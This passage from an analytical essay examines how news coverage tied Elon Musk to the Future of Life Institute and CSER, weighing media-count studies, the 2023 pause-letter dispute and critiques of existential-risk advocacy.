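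The letter had called for research, not a ban, and most of its short text was optimistic. Much of the alarm in the coverage came from what two signatories had said elsewhere. This happened again in July, when FLI published its letter on autonomous weapons. Mic's *The Biggest Geniuses in Tech Are Warning Us All About Killer Robots* named Musk first among the signatories and reused his line about the man with the pentagram, a remark he had made nine months earlier about AI in general.

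Some reporters linked the advisers to Musk's money. TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), a New York Times News Service story, reported that Stuart Russell was on FLI's "board" and had received some of Musk's grant, which was useful information for judging Russell's independence.

### How often the press named Musk

These examples are too few to show what was typical. Researchers have counted names across many articles, which gives a better idea of how prominent Musk was, but none counted mentions of his ties to FLI or CSER.

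The earliest count, from 2018, is the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, which reports that 12 per cent of articles about AI mentioned Musk. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT*, counted the people quoted in 905 German newspaper articles about AI systems that write text. The media-monitoring firm Carma, in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, measured how coverage of AI leaders was divided among them.

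| Study | Sample | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | eight months of AI coverage in six UK outlets | 12% of articles mentioned him |
| Lüders and colleagues | ten German newspapers, November 2022 to April 2024 | 33 of 1,247 appearances by quoted people (2.65%); Sam Altman of OpenAI had 32 |
| Carma | 12,000 articles from 2025, drawn from 500 outlets in 37 markets | 27% of coverage of AI leaders; Altman had 33% |

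Each percentage has a different denominator, so together they do not show a fall followed by a rise. An article can mention Musk without quoting him, and Carma compared him only with other leaders. The German figure looks small partly because reporters quoted so many people. If each of Musk's 33 appearances was in a separate article, he was quoted in about one in twenty of the 689 articles that quoted anyone on the subject. Even so, he was quoted about as often as Altman, who ran the company that had made ChatGPT.

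Counting mentions of Musk also doesn't show why he was mentioned. By 2025 he owned an AI company and was fighting OpenAI in public, and Carma lists that fight among the year's main stories. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined three months of New York Times articles and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. One article covered a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that researches online hate, and the reporter soon moved on to Musk's other lawsuits. That article would count the same as a report of his views on extinction.

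A count also cannot show what readers came to believe. Hearing the warnings from a successful engineer may have led some readers to trust them more and others to trust them less. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that danger and risk took up a larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT appeared, but cautioned that its frequencies "do not allow to establish causality". Researchers could measure Musk's effect by giving similar groups of readers the same article with and without his name and then asking what they thought of the field, but none of these studies did so.

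The German study comes closest to showing that an FLI project changed the debate. Before April 2023, most of the people quoted were ordinary users of chatbots or people affected by them. That month, users and those affected fell to 15 per cent, while developers made up 35 per cent and people offering moral judgements 18 per cent. Lüders and colleagues suggest that FLI's pause letter, published in late March, may explain the change. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, which could have led reporters to quote more developers even without the letter. Cision (2023), a media-monitoring company, included both events in its timeline of AI coverage and credited the big jumps in visibility to Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

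### The pause letter and the words "Musk-backed"

The pause letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March 2023, when Reuters published a story about experts who "disown" a "Musk-backed campaign". The letter cited 12 pieces of research, and four experts whose work it cited objected.

One of them was Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google and was now at the AI company Hugging Face. She told Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She also said that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted a set of priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI". She added that ignoring people whom AI already harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

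The letter's citations included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Mitchell had written with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. In a joint reply, the four accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype" and argued that responsibility lies with the people who build AI systems, not with the systems. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut agreed with parts of the letter but objected to how it used her work. She had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

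In the text that Gulf News reprinted, Reuters described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation". Reuters later corrected this to "a major donor" and added a note about the change. The correction was needed because Buterin's gift in 2021 was much larger than the Musk Foundation's. "Major donor" is fair as history, since Musk had paid for most of FLI's first grant programme, but the present tense suggested that FLI still depended on him.

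The headline kept the phrase "Musk-backed" after the correction. The phrase was accurate in that Musk had signed the letter, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he had paid for the campaign or started it. Lüders and colleagues list Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Russell ahead of Musk among the signatories. "Bengio-backed" would have been just as accurate, and it would have told readers that the experts disagreed among themselves. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, told Reuters that he stood by the letter.

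Tegmark replied for FLI. He found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and said Musk had not helped draft the letter. He added that citing a paper meant only that its writers supported the sentence citing it, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

This answers the suspicion about Musk better than it answers Mitchell. She had objected to which dangers FLI put first, without claiming that Musk wrote the letter, and her objection would stand even if he had never given the institute money. The suspicion about Musk also soon became more plausible. According to Cision's timeline, he posted about "TruthGPT", an AI system of his own, on 17 April, less than three weeks after the letter came out. That casts doubt on his reasons for signing, but not on Bengio's or Russell's.

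Dori-Hacohen called it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda and untruth, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for data that her laboratory used. FLI had no part in either matter, but because Musk had signed its letter, press coverage of it included complaints about how he ran Twitter that were unrelated to AI risk.

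Musk's name remained a convenient way to identify the letter. In July, Fortune (2023) described it as the work of 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers, "including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak".

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

When FLI organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, it still used famous names to get attention but no longer needed Musk's. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) led with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and identified FLI as the group behind the 2023 pause letter. An AFP report on Space Daily called FLI "a US-based NGO that campaigns against the dangers of AI" and listed Hinton, Russell and Bengio before the celebrities. Gizmodo mentioned Musk as one of more than 33,000 people who had signed the pause letter, and noted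 that the AI companies had ignored it.

FLI also began to present itself as an opponent of the technology industry. Its March press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), announced a set of AI principles "amid a rising backlash to Silicon Valley overreach". FLI would have found this position harder to adopt if the public had seen it as Musk's institute.

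Some academic writing still presents the older image. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the claims bold but poorly supported. Their introduction calls Musk an "FLI external advisor" and presents his alliance with Trump as perhaps the most striking case of existential-risk thinking combining with political power. That description of his role was probably out of date, since FLI had taken down its list of advisers by October 2025.

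The political argument has a bigger weakness, because an alliance between Musk and Trump does not show that concern about extinction shaped either man's actions. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move the existential-risk agenda into US policy, yet they describe him as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster. They seem to treat closeness to powerful technology investors as evidence that FLI's ideas are influential, even though those investors disagree about the risk.

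### Attention and respectability

People who think famous supporters helped the field usually cite the attention they brought. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* begins its passage on why interest in AI safety had grown with Hawking, Musk, Wozniak and Bill Gates. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, one commenter said that Musk's remarks "reach a slightly different audience to the usual". Others were uneasy about a forecast of his that had since disappeared from the web, and one brought up the boy who cried wolf.

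*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces how public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 influenced government documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Galanos objects to this influence because the "prestigious commentators" who gave the warnings were experts in other subjects, while people who knew AI were largely missing from the debate. This criticism is too sweeping for FLI, which had Russell and Rossi on its board and many AI researchers at its first conference. It fits newspaper coverage better, since newspapers tended to put Musk and Hawking at the top.

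The timing suggests that Musk's adviser roles did little to draw media attention to AI risk. He was advising CSER by the summer of 2014, but the reports that made him the face of AI risk were about a tweet and an answer to a question at MIT. In December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the subject, a month before FLI's letter and Musk's pledge.

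Musk's money probably did more for the field's respectability than his name did. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk's pledge was about ten times what either of these groups, the best known in the field, spent in a year, and it let university researchers work on AI safety with ordinary grants. But many of those researchers had signed FLI's letter before he pledged anything, so the grants strengthened the respectability that Russell and others had already begun to give the field.

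Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They said hype could damage their research by making people expect or fear more than they could deliver, though many admitted to exaggerating a little themselves to win funding.

### A billionaire's project, or science fiction

The harshest replies of 2014 to 2016 came from people in technology. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of AI takeover to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", which Scientific American described as a jab at Musk. Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, answered Musk and Hawking by asking whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* criticized the "growing hysteria" and mocked Gates,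 Hawking and Musk as "A.I. Avengers".

All three were attacking what famous men had said, and Musk could have provoked them without advising either organisation. The comparison with science fiction was also older than his ties, though he made the problem worse by talking about the *Terminator* and the demon. Price had worried about it when he was setting up CSER. In an article for The Independent on 1 May 2014, before FLI's launch, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark used the film *Transcendence* to introduce the subject and wrote that it was "tempting to dismiss" highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". The University of Nottingham's history of such warnings quotes the article.

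The suspicion that researchers were working for a billionaire fits the dates better, because it could arise only once his money was involved. The Christian Science Monitor was already reassuring readers about "rich weirdos" the day after the pledge. In June 2016, Hackaday (2016), a website for electronics hobbyists, said it understood why people wrote papers about killer AI, "especially when [Elon Musk] is sending you grant money". This was unfair to grant winners such as Veloso, whose project had nothing to do with killer machines, but most readers knew who Musk was and would never see a list of the projects.

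Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader criticism that depends much less on Musk. According to Bareis and colleagues, Gebru and Torres trace talk of existential risk from AI to a "TESCREAL bundle" of seven ideologies. These include transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. If they are right, the field's problems began well before 2014, and Musk's adviser roles were at most a sign of them.

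Some sceptics doubted the technical claim without dismissing the call for action. Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quoted a review in which Edward Moore Geist of Stanford wrote that superintelligence was a problem that "probably does not exist". He still thought that Bostrom and Musk were right to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously.

### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk's own voice

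Several accounts from the time explain the interest in AI risk without the ties, though few people have argued outright that the ties made no difference. The World Economic Forum article attributed the interest to comments by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Shanks (2015), in *Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, presented FLI's letter as the latest in a series of warnings, after Hawking's in May and December 2014 and Musk's in October.

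The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter, later blamed Bostrom's book for the alarming news coverage. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni, agreed that the book had made an impact but attributed this to how clearly it explained the danger. Both sides explained what had happened without relying on Musk's place on a board.

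The order of events supports them for 2014. Hawking's article appeared before any known record of Musk as an adviser, and Bostrom's book would have come out without him. Musk's influence is harder to separate from the book's, because his August tweet brought it to people who did not read philosophy. But he tweeted as a public figure and did not need a title from CSER or FLI to do so.

Hawking and Bostrom also advised both CSER and FLI, and Hawking had written his May article with one of FLI's founders. The two institutes may therefore have mattered a good deal to the spread of these warnings, even if Musk's role as an adviser did not.

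Ignoring Musk's ties is harder to justify after January 2015. His pledge made news and gave critics a reason to ask who was paying for the research. It was still affecting how reporters described FLI in 2023, when Reuters made a mistake about the Musk Foundation's money. Neither Bostrom's book nor anything Musk had said at MIT could have led to that mistake.
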